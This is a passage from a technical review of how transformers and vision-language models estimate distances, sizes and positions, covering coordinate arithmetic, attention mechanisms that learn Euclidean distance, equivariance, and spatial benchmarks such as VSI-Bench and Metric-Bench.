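About half of the errors were arithmetic. In the rest, the model misplaced the letters, which happened more often as the grids grew. A model receives the grid as one long line of text, so it has to count symbols to find a row and a column, and it counts unreliably. In a related task, the models had to say which quarter of the grid contained the X. They often misread the X's position, but usually named the right quarter for the position they had read. Removing the spaces between the dots helped, probably because the OpenAI tokenizer then merged long runs of dots into single tokens, leaving fewer tokens to count.

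Written coordinates make this counting unnecessary. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) gave models a starting point and instructions such as "move right 2 steps and then forward 1", and asked for the final coordinates. "Forward" meant the direction the walker was facing, so each turn changed the meaning of the next instruction. On flat grids, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got between 9% and 33% right, GPT-4o got 71% and Gemini 3 Pro got 100%. The arithmetic is trivial, and the weaker models failed mainly at keeping track of direction. One wrote that it was facing −Y with +Y to its right, when +Y would be behind it. Gemini 3 Pro also located objects relative to a viewer without error, so the leading models can do basic tasks of this kind.

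An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, looked for such positions in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. The models had to follow a series of movement commands and choose the final position from several options, answering at once. Linear probes explained about 40% of the variation in the true coordinates in the middle or later layers, and the signal faded before the last layer. An and colleagues conclude that the models represent position but use that representation only weakly. Some fading is expected, though, because the last layers have to prepare the next token. Llama also chose the right option only 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, so it may have failed at the answer format more than at the task.

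Small models also struggle to calculate with real coordinates when they have to answer immediately. In *Can Large Language Models Integrate Spatial Data?*, Han, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) gave five models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, the coordinates of a pavement and a road and asked whether the pavement ran alongside the road. Accuracy stayed below 60% when the models had only the raw coordinates. When the researchers added precomputed figures, such as the smallest distance and angle between the two lines, accuracy rose above 90%. A simple rule based only on the angle was right 94.8% of the time, so with these figures the models needed to do little more than choose a sensible cut-off.

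Larger models can calculate distances from coordinates well if they may write out their working. For points on the Earth, the calculation is much harder than for a box, because the shortest path follows the curve of the planet. With latitudes $\phi$, longitudes $\lambda$ and a radius $R$ of 6,371 km, the haversine formula gives

$$d = 2R \arcsin \sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\Delta\phi}{2} + \cos\phi_1 \cos\phi_2 \sin^2\frac{\Delta\lambda}{2}}$$

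In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) tested 14 models without tools on calculating the distance between two coordinates and on 16 other tasks. One question gave the coordinates of Djenné in Mali and Parbhani in India, which are 8,610.5 km apart. The models averaged 90.6% on the distance task, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.9%.

Models did much worse on longer calculations. They averaged 16.1% on finding a point part of the way along a route and 11.0% on finding the area of a polygon, where nine of the 14 models scored zero. GPT-4.1 named the right method for the area of a region of Australia but skipped the working and answered 2,200,000 km², about six times the true area of 371,518 km². In another case, it dropped a digit from a map coordinate and gave a value about ten times too small. So although Bolton and colleagues found small errors in single multiplications,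 the result of a longer calculation may still be far from the right size.

### Distances between named places

If a question gives only the names of two towns, the model has to recall where they are before it can calculate anything. Truong and colleagues tested this knowledge in reverse, giving models coordinates and asking for the city. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right city 23.0% of the time, and the average was 7.3%. Most wrong answers named a city in the right country, and often the model chose a larger place nearby. In another test, they gave a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude. Only 8.3% of the answers were within a tenth of a degree, which is at most about 11 km.

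Masis and O'Connor (2025), in *Coordinates from Context*, compared recall of a location with reasoning about it, using 1,000 places from Wikipedia. The model received the place's name and country, a description without the name (such as "about midway between Winsford and Crewe"), or the same description with the coordinates of the places it mentioned. The table gives the average distance in kilometres between the centre of the area the model chose and the centre of the true one.

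| Model | Name and country | Description only | Description and coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 333 | 115 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 222 | 120 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 264 | 69 | 92 |

Masis and O'Connor conclude that the models struggle more to recall locations than to reason about them. The first and last columns support this, but the last adds both a description and coordinates. The middle column shows that the description alone accounts for much of the improvement. Adding the coordinates helped the two smaller models and made the largest one worse. The description probably helps because the models know roughly where the places it mentions are, and have more trouble with an obscure place that they know only by name.

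An error of 200 km in a town's position makes little difference to its estimated distance from another continent, but it makes the estimated distance to a neighbouring town meaningless. In *DistRAG*, Schneider, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked the 2023 version of GPT-4 for distances between towns in Australia and required it to reply with only a number. Its root mean square error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight, was about 318 km, or about twice the 160 km between Newcastle and Sydney. When a program looked up the stored distance and added it to the prompt, the error fell to zero.

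When the prompt gives the distance, the model only has to copy it. In a harder set of 20 questions, the model had to find a town about as far from a given town as two other towns were from each other. It had to write its own database query and answered none of the questions. When Schneider and colleagues gave it a template for the query, it answered all of them correctly. As with a calculator, the model needed help deciding what to look up.

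## What the transformer assumes about space

A neural network has to learn rules such as Pythagoras' theorem from examples, whereas a program that calculates distances has the theorem built in. An inductive bias is an assumption in a network's design that makes some rules easier to learn than others. The standard transformer has no inductive bias about physical space, which is the basis for the claim that transformers cannot do geometry. It may still be able to learn geometry, and researchers who work on molecules and proteins have tested this in detail.

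### Shifted patterns and rotated objects

Convolutional networks, long the usual design for images, have a strong inductive bias. In effect, they assume that a pattern stays the same when it is shifted. A convolution slides one small filter over the whole picture, so a mug on the left produces the same response as a mug on the right, and the network has to learn what a mug looks like only once.

Networks for molecules and other three-dimensional objects often make a similar assumption about rotation, that a rotated object is the same object. The assumption takes two forms:

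$$f(gx) = f(x) \ \ \text{(invariance)}, \qquad f(gx) = \rho(g)\,f(x) \ \ \text{(equivariance)}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $g$ is a change to it such as a rotation, and $\rho(g)$ is the matching change to the output. Suppose the 30 × 40 × 120 cm box has one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at (30, 40, 120). A quarter turn about the vertical axis moves the opposite corner to (−40, 30, 120). The diagonal's length is still 130 cm and the volume is still 144 litres, so both are invariant. The arrow from the origin to the opposite corner turns exactly as the box does, so it is equivariant.

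Ordinary layers don't guarantee either property. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives an example using a step in many networks that replaces negative values with zero. A half turn takes the point (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which the step then changes to (0, 0). If the step comes first, it leaves (1, 1) unchanged, and the half turn gives (−1, −1). Because the order changes the result, a network with this step can treat a box and its rotated copy as unrelated. Special layers can make a network exactly equivariant, but they usually run more slowly on current hardware and can be hard to train.

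### What standard attention compares

Attention compares two tokens with a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. The first vector, the query $q_i$, comes from the token that is collecting information, and the second, the key $k_j$, from a token it might collect from. The softmax function turns the scores into the attention weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

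where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Neither formula mentions position. If every token may attend to every other, shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. This is an inductive bias too, since it assumes that the input is a set without an order.

Text does have an order, so language models add position encodings. Islam, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Transformers*, compare the two main kinds. Absolute encodings add a vector for each position to the token's own vector, which says nothing about how positions relate to each other. Rotary encodings turn the query and the key by angles that depend on their positions, and the score then depends only on the gap between the two positions:

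$$s_{ij} \propto q_i^\top R(p_j - p_i)\, k_j$$

With rotary position embedding, attention treats a pattern the same way when it shifts to another position, as convolution does. The rotation $R$ acts on the model's internal vectors and is unrelated to rotating an object.

In a language model, $p$ is a token's place in the text. If a prompt puts a lamp at (2, 3) and a door at (800, 3), the two pairs of coordinates are a few tokens apart, and they would be just as close in the text if the door were at (8, 3). In a vision encoder, $p$ is a patch's place in the image, where a mug and the mountain behind it can be neighbours. Both kinds of model have to learn about physical distance from training.

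### How a dot product can measure distance

Ellmen, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance*, worked out how an unmodified transformer could do this if it received coordinates as values. The obstacle is that a squared distance has three terms:

$$(x_1 - x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2x_1x_2$$

A dot product easily supplies $x_1x_2$, but not the two squares. Layer normalisation, which the first section's formula for a transformer layer left out, can supply them. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation.

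For one coordinate $x$, Ellmen and colleagues use the embedding $(x, -x, 1, -1)$. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1+x^2)/2}$, so dividing by the standard deviation brings $x^2$ into every entry:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x, -x, 1, -1) = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{1+x^2}}\,(x, -x, 1, -1)$$

The dot product of two such vectors is

$$\frac{4(1 + x_1x_2)}{\sqrt{(1+x_1^2)(1+x_2^2)}} \approx 4 - 2(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

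The approximation holds when both coordinates are small. For coordinates of 0.1 and 0.2, the exact value is 4 × 1.02 / √(1.01 × 1.04) = 3.981, and the approximation gives 4 − 2 × 0.01 = 3.980.

Softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score. The constant 4 multiplies every term by the same factor and cancels. What remains is a weight that depends only on distance:

$$A_{ij} \propto e^{-a\,(x_i - x_j)^2}$$

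This is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the token's own position. Learned weights can make the curve narrower or wider by changing $a$. If $a$ is 1 and distance is in metres, a point one metre away gets 37% of the weight of a point at the same place, and a point two metres away gets 2%.

In three dimensions, the embedding has a pair of entries for each coordinate, and the exponent adds up the squared differences along the three axes. For opposite corners of the box, that sum is 900 + 1,600 + 14,400, which is the squared distance by Pythagoras' theorem. Attention can therefore do the squaring and adding in a single step for every pair of points at once. But it uses the result as a weight, so the model would need further steps to write the distance as 130.

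The approximation requires small coordinates. If 30 and 40 enter the embedding unchanged, the exact dot product is 3.9999, almost the same as for two identical points, while the approximation gives −196. Dividing all the coordinates by a constant first and scaling the scores back up afterwards fixes this, and a transformer's learned weights can do both.

Without the constants 1 and −1, layer normalisation would turn $(x, -x)$ into $(1, -1)$ for every positive $x$, so 30 and 120 would become identical. Layer normalisation can therefore preserve a length or erase it, depending on the vector's other entries.

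### Whether trained transformers do this

Ellmen and colleagues tested the theory on a small transformer and 10,000 sets of five random points. They trained one head's raw attention scores to match a function of the distance between points, $e^{-|x_i - x_j|^p}$, with $p$ ranging from 0.5 to 4. The fit was best at $p = 2$, the Gaussian that the derivation predicts. They then varied the length of the vectors that a head compares. For points in one to four dimensions, the vectors needed only two more values than there were dimensions. Five values were therefore enough for three-dimensional space, far fewer than even small language models use.

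With only 100 training examples, the transformer did well on those examples and badly on new ones. When the researchers rotated each set of points to a new random angle every time it came up in training, the errors on training and new examples became almost equal. This technique, called data augmentation, needs no new data.

These simulations show that a transformer can learn distance when the training target is a function of distance. The protein experiment is a harder test because the models were not trained to predict distances. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded up in space. Ellmen and colleagues hid some of the amino acids in about 36,000 chains and trained two nearly identical transformers to fill them in. One of the two also received the coordinates of each amino acid.

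The model with coordinates reached a perplexity of 6.5 on its training data, against 11.9 for the model without them. A perplexity of 6.5 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 6.5 equally likely options. It also filled in about 38% of the hidden amino acids correctly, compared with 23%. Some improvement was expected, because a protein's shape provides a lot of information about its parts. The attention weights are more specific evidence. In the early layers of the model with coordinates, they fell with distance along a curve close to a Gaussian, while in the other model they did not vary with distance.

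*Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (Kreiman, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard transformer trained to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' raw coordinates. Specialised networks for this task usually ignore atoms beyond a radius chosen by their designers. The transformer had no such limit, but in its early layers attention fell roughly with the square of the distance, dropping off at 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers usually set the limit. In later layers it fell more slowly. Some heads followed other rules, such as attending to a fixed number of nearest neighbours.

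Kreiman and colleagues also generated artificial energies from a known formula, $1/r^\alpha$, where $r$ is the distance between two atoms, and compared the true exponent $\alpha$ with how fast attention fell with distance. With little data and a small model, the learned exponents rose and fell with the true ones but had the wrong values. They moved closer to the true values as the data and the model grew. The researchers explain how this is possible with a construction much like the one above, in which several Gaussians of different widths add up to approximately $1/r^\alpha$.

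### Learning rotation from examples

Data augmentation can teach a transformer some symmetries much more easily than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained very small transformers to identify objects from clouds of points, using a limited number of altered copies of each object. The models needed few copies to learn to recognize shifted or resized objects, and somewhat more for rotated ones. Combinations of these changes were harder, and stretching and shearing, which alter the angles within an object, were harder still. For those two, the models remained less accurate even with many copies. The models also handled changes larger than any in their training, although they did worst on large shifts.

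The researchers then looked inside the trained models. To cancel out a shift, a model concentrated its attention on a single point and subtracted that point from the others, leaving only their positions relative to it. When an object turned, the attention weights hardly changed. Layer normalisation made it easy to cancel out differences in size, because dividing a vector by its standard deviation removes its overall scale.

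Ignoring size helps a model name an object, since a large chair and a small chair are both chairs, but a model has to use size to make metric estimates. Whether a transformer learns to ignore size depends on the training task. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained transformers to predict the centre of the object part that each point belonged to. The correct answer grows with the object, and the predictions mostly did too.

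Learned symmetry is only approximate. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, tested a transformer-based network that predicts the energies of materials and the forces in them. They rotated each input in many directions, turned the predictions back and measured how much these disagreed. A perfectly equivariant network would give no disagreement. The median disagreement was 10% of the network's ordinary error for energy and 31% for forces, which have a direction as well as a size.

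The best-known system to rely on this approach is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules attached to them. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, used an equivariant module to place amino acids in space. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the replacement, which works directly on raw atom coordinates and has no equivariant processing. The new module learns to recover the true positions of atoms from positions with random noise added, and the structures it trains on are randomly rotated and shifted. The team had already found that removing most of the old module's complexity reduced accuracy only slightly. Dropping equivariance made the system simpler and better able to handle other kinds of molecule.

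AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than specialised tools in almost every category tested. This doesn't show that removing equivariance helped, because much else changed at the same time. It also differs from a plain transformer because it keeps a large component that describes how each pair of parts in the molecule is related and passes that description to the module that places the atoms.

### Whether built-in symmetry still pays

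If a transformer can learn symmetry from rotated copies, building it in may be wasted effort once there is enough data and computing power. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, using simulated scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide. A network saw the scene at two moments and had to predict where every object would be at the next. They compared a standard transformer with a similar equivariant one, which had the symmetry built in, while varying the number of arithmetic operations used in training (the training compute) over a thousandfold range.

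The equivariant transformer had about half the loss at every compute budget. The loss is the average squared error in position, so half the loss means errors in distance about 1.4 times smaller. According to the fitted curves, ten times the compute cut the loss by 46% for the standard transformer and 42% for the equivariant one, a difference within the margin of uncertainty.

When the researchers held compute fixed and reduced the number of distinct scenes, the standard transformer fell much further behind the equivariant model. Training it on randomly transformed copies of the scenes closed that gap, provided it went through the data thousands of times. When there was so much data that each scene appeared only once in training, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant model kept its lead.

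Brehmer and colleagues note several limits. They studied a single task, and their largest training run used about a millionth of the compute used for the largest language models of the time. They also measured compute by counting theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ by up to ten times in training time. Standard transformers run more efficiently on existing hardware, so the lead could be smaller in hours than in operations.

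Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with compute. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecules to predict energies and forces. By their fitted curves, ten times the compute reduces the error by 28% for a network with no built-in symmetry and by 60% for the one with the most detailed treatment of rotation. The gap also widened when they measured training time on identical hardware. Penalising the network with no built-in symmetry for wrong predictions on rotated copies of the molecules did not make it improve any faster as compute grew.

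The plain network in that comparison was not a transformer, because standard transformers became unstable when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh scaled them up for this task. The result may therefore apply less to transformers than to the simple network used instead. Using molecules from the same collection, Kreiman and colleagues trained a billion-parameter transformer that was competitive on some measures with a specialised network given the same training compute.

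Designers can also add some symmetry without adding computation or parameters. Islam and colleagues ran the same attention step from several viewpoints at once. In one version, the viewpoints are the 12 rotations that leave a regular tetrahedron looking the same. Each viewpoint replaces one or more ordinary attention heads, so the amount of computation stays the same, and all the viewpoints share their weights, so the number of parameters falls. The table compares the tetrahedral version with an otherwise identical transformer that has a single viewpoint.

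| Task | One viewpoint | 12 viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Naming scanned objects (accuracy) | 83.7% | 86.1% |
| Generating small molecules (share that are stable) | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Predicting forces on a protein's atoms (squared error, lower is better) | 2.60 | 2.36 |

The scanned objects all stand upright, so that task doesn't require a model to ignore rotation. Islam and colleagues also saw a gain in naming objects in ordinary images, and suggest that sharing weights helps because edges and parts recur at many angles within an image. The guarantee holds exactly only for the 12 rotations, and the model has to learn to handle the angles in between.

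Lippmann and Hamprecht review the wider evidence on equivariance, call it conflicting, and advise against a general rule for building symmetry in or leaving it out. The disagreement is about efficiency. Studies on both sides include plain networks that learned geometry well enough to make useful predictions, and these results rule out the strong claim that transformers cannot do geometry at all.

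### What a language model receives instead

None of these experiments tested a language model, so applying their results to one is an inference. The transformers that learned geometry received coordinates as continuous values, and most also trained on randomly rotated copies of the data. An ordinary language model has neither advantage when it reads coordinates as text.

Rotating the point (30, 40) by one degree about the origin moves it to roughly (29.3, 40.5), less than one unit away. A network that takes the coordinates as numeric values gets almost the same input as before, but a language model that reads numbers digit by digit gets 2|9|.|3 in place of 3|0 and has to work out from its hidden states that the two numbers are close.

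A language model also has to collect each point's coordinates from several tokens. In the protein model, one token carried all three coordinates of an amino acid, so a single dot product could compare two positions. In text, the corner (30, 40, 120) takes at least three numeral tokens, plus brackets and commas. Attention has to combine the coordinates into one vector before the model can compare that corner with another, which uses some of the model's limited number of layers.

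The way models store size may also make distances harder to estimate. The experiments in the third section found that hidden states hold a number's size on a roughly logarithmic scale. If attention applied the Gaussian mechanism to such a scale, it would respond to ratios rather than differences. Positions 10 and 20 are 10 cm apart, as are 110 and 120, but on a base-2 scale the first pair would be a full unit apart and the second only about an eighth of a unit. Hidden states also contain other information about numbers, so a model could learn to correct for this, but that would be one more thing to learn.

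Ordinary text seldom describes the same room twice with the axes rotated, so a language model has few chances to learn that the two descriptions mean the same thing. Together, these differences could explain why small models did so badly with coordinates written as text when they had to answer at once. These differences don't prevent a model from working through Pythagoras' theorem step by step, which needs only arithmetic. One could test this explanation directly by training two language models that differ only in whether they receive coordinates as digits or as numerical values, then asking both for the same distances.

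Images give a vision-language model continuous values, but these are colours, not positions. Some developers add a separate module that supplies three-dimensional information.

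## Estimating distance and size from images and video

An image gives a model evidence about size that a question alone lacks, but the evidence is incomplete. A camera records the direction each ray of light came from, not how far it travelled, so a single picture cannot determine the size of the objects in it. This limit applies equally to people, measuring software and vision-language models (VLMs).

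### Why one picture fits many sizes

In the simplest description of a camera, light travels in straight lines through a small hole onto a sensor. An object with real height $H$ at distance $Z$ then has this height in the image:

$$h = \frac{f H}{Z}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length, the distance from the pinhole to the sensor, expressed in pixels. If $f$ is 1,000 pixels, an object 1 m tall at a distance of 4 m covers 1,000 × 1 ÷ 4 = 250 pixels. An object 2 m tall at 8 m also covers 250 pixels. Doubling every length in a room, including the distance to the camera, leaves the picture unchanged. A photograph can therefore show that a table is half as high as a door, but not that the door is 2 m high.

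To answer in metres, a model needs at least one length from outside the image, such as the known height of a reference object. If a door is 2 m high and covers 500 pixels, a metre at that distance covers 250 pixels, and a box next to the door that covers 75 pixels is 30 cm high. A box that covers 75 pixels but stands halfway between the camera and the door is only 15 cm high, so the model also has to judge relative distances.

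A second picture also helps. When the camera moves sideways by a distance $B$, the image of an object shifts by $fB/Z$ pixels. If the camera moves 10 cm, the object at 4 m shifts by 25 pixels and the one at 8 m by 12.5, so the model can tell them apart. But it has to know how far the camera moved, because a room twice as large and a movement twice as long give the same two pictures. The focal length alone doesn't determine the scale either, since it only converts pixels into angles. Camera data determine the scale if they include something like the camera's height above the floor or a depth reading.

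Without any of these, the model has only its prior, such as the usual height of a door. Li and Yu (2026), in *From Hallucination to Grounding*, withheld the camera data from their test to find out whether models can use the usual sizes of objects as anchors. Relying on a prior is not a fault in itself. A model that assumes a door has the usual height and works out the size of a box from it is still measuring, but one that gives the usual size of such a box without comparing it with anything is not.

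Dividing an image into tokens also makes small differences in size harder to measure. In Gemma 3, each visual token covers a square 56 pixels wide, so an object 250 pixels tall spans fewer than five tokens. A 10% difference in its height is 25 pixels, less than half the width of a token. The token's vector can still record where an edge falls within its square, but only if the vision encoder has learned to keep that detail.

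### VSI-Bench and its faults

VSI-Bench, the set of questions about indoor videos that Yang and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025, is a widely used test of these skills. Its answer key came from existing 3D scans of the rooms. *ReVSI* checked three types of question by hand and found many errors in the key. Incomplete scans had given some doors and windows implausible heights, and some objects clearly visible in the videos were missing from the scans. The program that calculated floor areas also made large errors in open-plan spaces.

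Models also rarely receive a whole video. With 16 evenly spaced frames, 23% of the distance questions in VSI-Bench concerned an object that none of the frames showed, compared with 3% with 64 frames. The benchmark's answers were also unevenly distributed, with 2 being the correct answer to 53% of the counting questions. A program that always answered 2 would have scored 62 out of 100 on those questions.

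The rebuilt benchmark covers 381 scenes and 5,365 objects, which the researchers labelled and measured themselves. They matched every question to the frames a model receives. They dropped distances under 1 m, which a model can often judge from a single frame, and objects that hardly vary in size, such as beds and toilets. They kept only 5% of the chairs between 75 and 95 cm, so that chairs of unusual size would count for more.

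The frequency baseline is the score for always giving the most common answer to a type of question. The rebuilding lowered this baseline from 29.9 to 17.4 on object size. On distance, the baseline rose from 32.0 to 40.1, probably because the remaining distances are proportionally closer to each other. Mean relative accuracy (MRA) gives a constant answer a fair amount of credit. For example, always answering 2.5 m scores 0.7 when the true distance is 3 m and 0.5 when it is 2 m.

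### Scores against the baseline

The table gives results on the rebuilt benchmark for some of the strongest models of late 2025, as MRA from 0 to 100.

| Model | Distance between objects | Object size | Room size | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency baseline | 40.1 | 17.4 | 20.9 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.5 | 73.9 | 63.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.7 | 79.3 | 51.9 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 70.4 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
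| InternVL3.5-38B | 60.6 | 70.2 | 58.4 | 43.8 |

On object size, every model beat the baseline by more than 50 points. Gemini 3 Pro's 79.3 is about what a model would score if it were wrong by 10% to 15% on every question. On distance, GPT-5.2 was barely ahead of the baseline, while Qwen3-VL-32B was 25 points above it, with roughly the score a model would get if it were wrong by 20% on every question. Qwen's average error in metres grew noticeably only for distances beyond 6 m. On counting, both open models did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer, although they had scored 74 on VSI-Bench, far ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini.

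The closed models answered only 1,093 questions, about 16% of the set, so gaps of a few points between their scores mean little. The prompt also required the reply to be only a number, so the models could not show their working.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford University computer scientist who helped build VSI-Bench, wrote in 2025 that such models "rarely perform better than chance" at estimating distance, orientation and size. Some earlier results fit this. On VSI-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 34.0 across all question types, the same as the frequency baseline. On the rebuilt test, Li's statement is nearly true of GPT-5.2 for distance. It is also nearly true of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-32B for direction, where they answered correctly 34.9% and 34.0% of the time, against a baseline of 31.9%. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.0% on direction, and on size the statement is wrong for every model in the table.

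### Answers that need no picture

A model can beat the baseline without measuring anything, by giving the usual size of whatever object the question names. As noted in the first section, the black-video test in *ReVSI* showed the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 doing this, but not the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The 8-billion-parameter versions differ in the same way. InternVL3.5 scored 65.0 on real videos and 50.3 on black ones, while Qwen3-VL scored 65.3 and 0.7.

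Qwen3-VL's low score on the black video shows that it doesn't answer this way when there is nothing to see. With a real video, it could still recognize a refrigerator and give the usual height of one, which would score well without any measuring. The black-video test can't detect models that use the video only to identify the object. Keeping mostly objects of unusual size partly guards against this.

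In a similar counting test, the researchers removed every frame that showed the object in question and kept the rest of the scene, so the right answer was always 0. People got all of these right. GPT-5.2 got 74.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 62.3%, Qwen3-VL-32B 50.5% and InternVL3.5-38B 9.1%. On black videos, the first three models were right at least 94% of the time, while InternVL3.5-38B was right 1.2% of the time and usually answered 2. So even the better models sometimes inferred objects from a familiar kind of room.

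In *Consistent Yet Wrong*, Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) tested whether VLMs rely on priors when estimating distance. They collected 176 pairs of image regions, each visible from 2 to 10 camera positions, and asked several VLMs how far apart the two regions were. The true distance doesn't depend on where the camera is, so a model that measures well should give the same answer from every position. The VLMs' answers were consistent, but they were often wrong and came from a small set of numbers. SpatialRGPT, a VLM built for spatial questions, had an average error of 7.5 m, compared with 4.6 m for ZoeDepth, a model that only estimates depth.

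Much of that gap comes from street scenes, where the average error was 8.1 m for ZoeDepth and 16.6 m for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. In photographs of real rooms, the best VLM had an average error of 0.58 m.

A model could also give a steady wrong answer because it measures carefully but on the wrong scale. To check this, Bhat and Yamasaki multiplied all of a model's answers by the single factor that fitted best. SpatialRGPT's error fell only from 7.5 to 7.2 m, so a wrong scale explains little of it. The error of VILA1.5-3B, a smaller model, fell from 15.1 to 6.8 m, so a wrong scale explains much of it. They also compared the hidden states for pictures that had led to the same answer. In Qwen2-VL, these states still changed with the camera position, which suggests that some information about the view was present but did not affect the answer. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier,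 so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

Removing the image also exposes weak tests, where a model can score nearly as well without it. Li and Yu asked models to describe a scene as a list of object sizes, distances and relations, and referred to the objects only by number so that the prompt gave no hint of what they were. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 42.7 out of 100 with the image and 39.5 without it, while random answers scored 28.1. Qwen could therefore get nearly all of its score by guessing plausible sizes for unknown objects. Gemini 3 Flash scored 68.8 with the image and 39.5 without it, so its answers did depend on the image.

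### Estimating from objects of known size

If the missing length were the main obstacle, supplying one should help a great deal. *Metric-Bench* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,340 questions about photographs of rooms, each of which supplies the true measurements of several objects. A typical question gives the length of one object, the height of a second and the width of a third, and asks for the length of a fourth. The table gives MRA for people and GPT-5-mini on a sample of 400 questions, and for Qwen3-VL-32B on all 1,340.

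| | Overall | Size | Distance from the camera | Distance between objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8 | 81.5 | 76.3 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.8 | 38.5 | 58.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2 | 42.1 | 49.8 | 22.3 |

The models scored about half as high as people overall, and less than a third as high on distances between objects. People were about equally good at every kind of question. One reason the models did worse on these distances is that the distance between two objects depends on the position of both, so an error in either position affects the estimate.

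Xi and colleagues trained a model for the task, and it scored 47.6 with no reference measurements, 48.3 with two, 48.6 with four and 46.9 with five. They conclude that a moderate number of references works best, but a gain of one point is very small for a test built around references. The model evidently relied mostly on other information, such as the usual sizes of objects or the look of rooms in its training data, which came from the same collection of scans as the test. They did not repeat this comparison with people or with models not trained for the task, so it is unclear whether GPT-5-mini made more use of the references.

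### Relations and metric estimates

Questions about relations, such as which of two objects is nearer, don't depend on overall scale, since the answer stays the same if everything in the scene doubles in size. Models should therefore do better on them than on metric estimates. In the scene descriptions that Li and Yu collected, 12 of 13 models scored higher on relations than on sizes and distances. The exception was GPT-5.2, which scored 64.6 on relations and 66.7 on metric estimates. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because a guess between left and right is correct half the time, while the metric score gives partial credit for being close.

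The same pattern persists in the models of late 2026. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation*, gave 18 leading models several photographs of a scene and asked for the position, size and orientation of each listed object in metres. One score, for layout, rates which objects are neighbours, the shape of the arrangement and the order of the objects along each axis. It is corrected so that a random arrangement gets about zero. The other, for metric accuracy, averages how well the objects are placed, how much the predicted boxes overlap with the true ones, and a penalty for wrong overall scale:

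$$S_{\text{scale}} = \max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{|\log s|}{\log 2}\right\}$$

The factor $s$ is the single multiplier that best fits the predicted positions to the true ones. If a model makes everything 20% too small, $s$ is 1.25 and this part of the score is 0.68. If everything is half or double the right size, this part is 0.

| Model | Order by depth | Depth in metres | Layout | Metric accuracy |
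|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.1 | 53.6 | 81.4 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7 | 41.8 | 71.3 | 41.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 38.8 | 68.7 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.9 | 49.5 | 66.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 83.3 | 47.1 | 68.5 | 36.7 |

All 18 models did better on layout than on metric accuracy in rooms, on tabletops and outdoors. GPT-6 Astra led on both, so stronger models are improving at metric estimates too. Wrong overall scale cannot fully explain the lower metric scores, because Wu and colleagues rescale each prediction before checking positions and overlaps. Models also placed objects wrongly relative to the camera and to each other.

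*Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), which has 500 questions about 20 scenes, shows the same weakness more sharply. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.6% of the questions about height and 92.8% of those about relative position, but only 27.4% of those about distance. No model scored above 34% on distance. There were only about 80 questions of each kind, so small differences between models are unreliable, but the gap between the height and distance scores is far too large to be due to chance.

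*FlowBench* (2026) tested models and people on real robot videos and simulated scenes. GPT-6 Astra scored 88.4% on the real scenes and 54.6% on the simulated ones, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.3% and 56.6%. Most of the drop came from questions that depend on distances between objects, such as which three are closest. Both models stayed above 90% on questions about left and right. People scored 13 points lower on the simulated scenes, mostly because of the same questions, so those scenes were harder to judge. The models' scores fell more than twice as much, possibly in part because they had seen some of the public robot videos during training.

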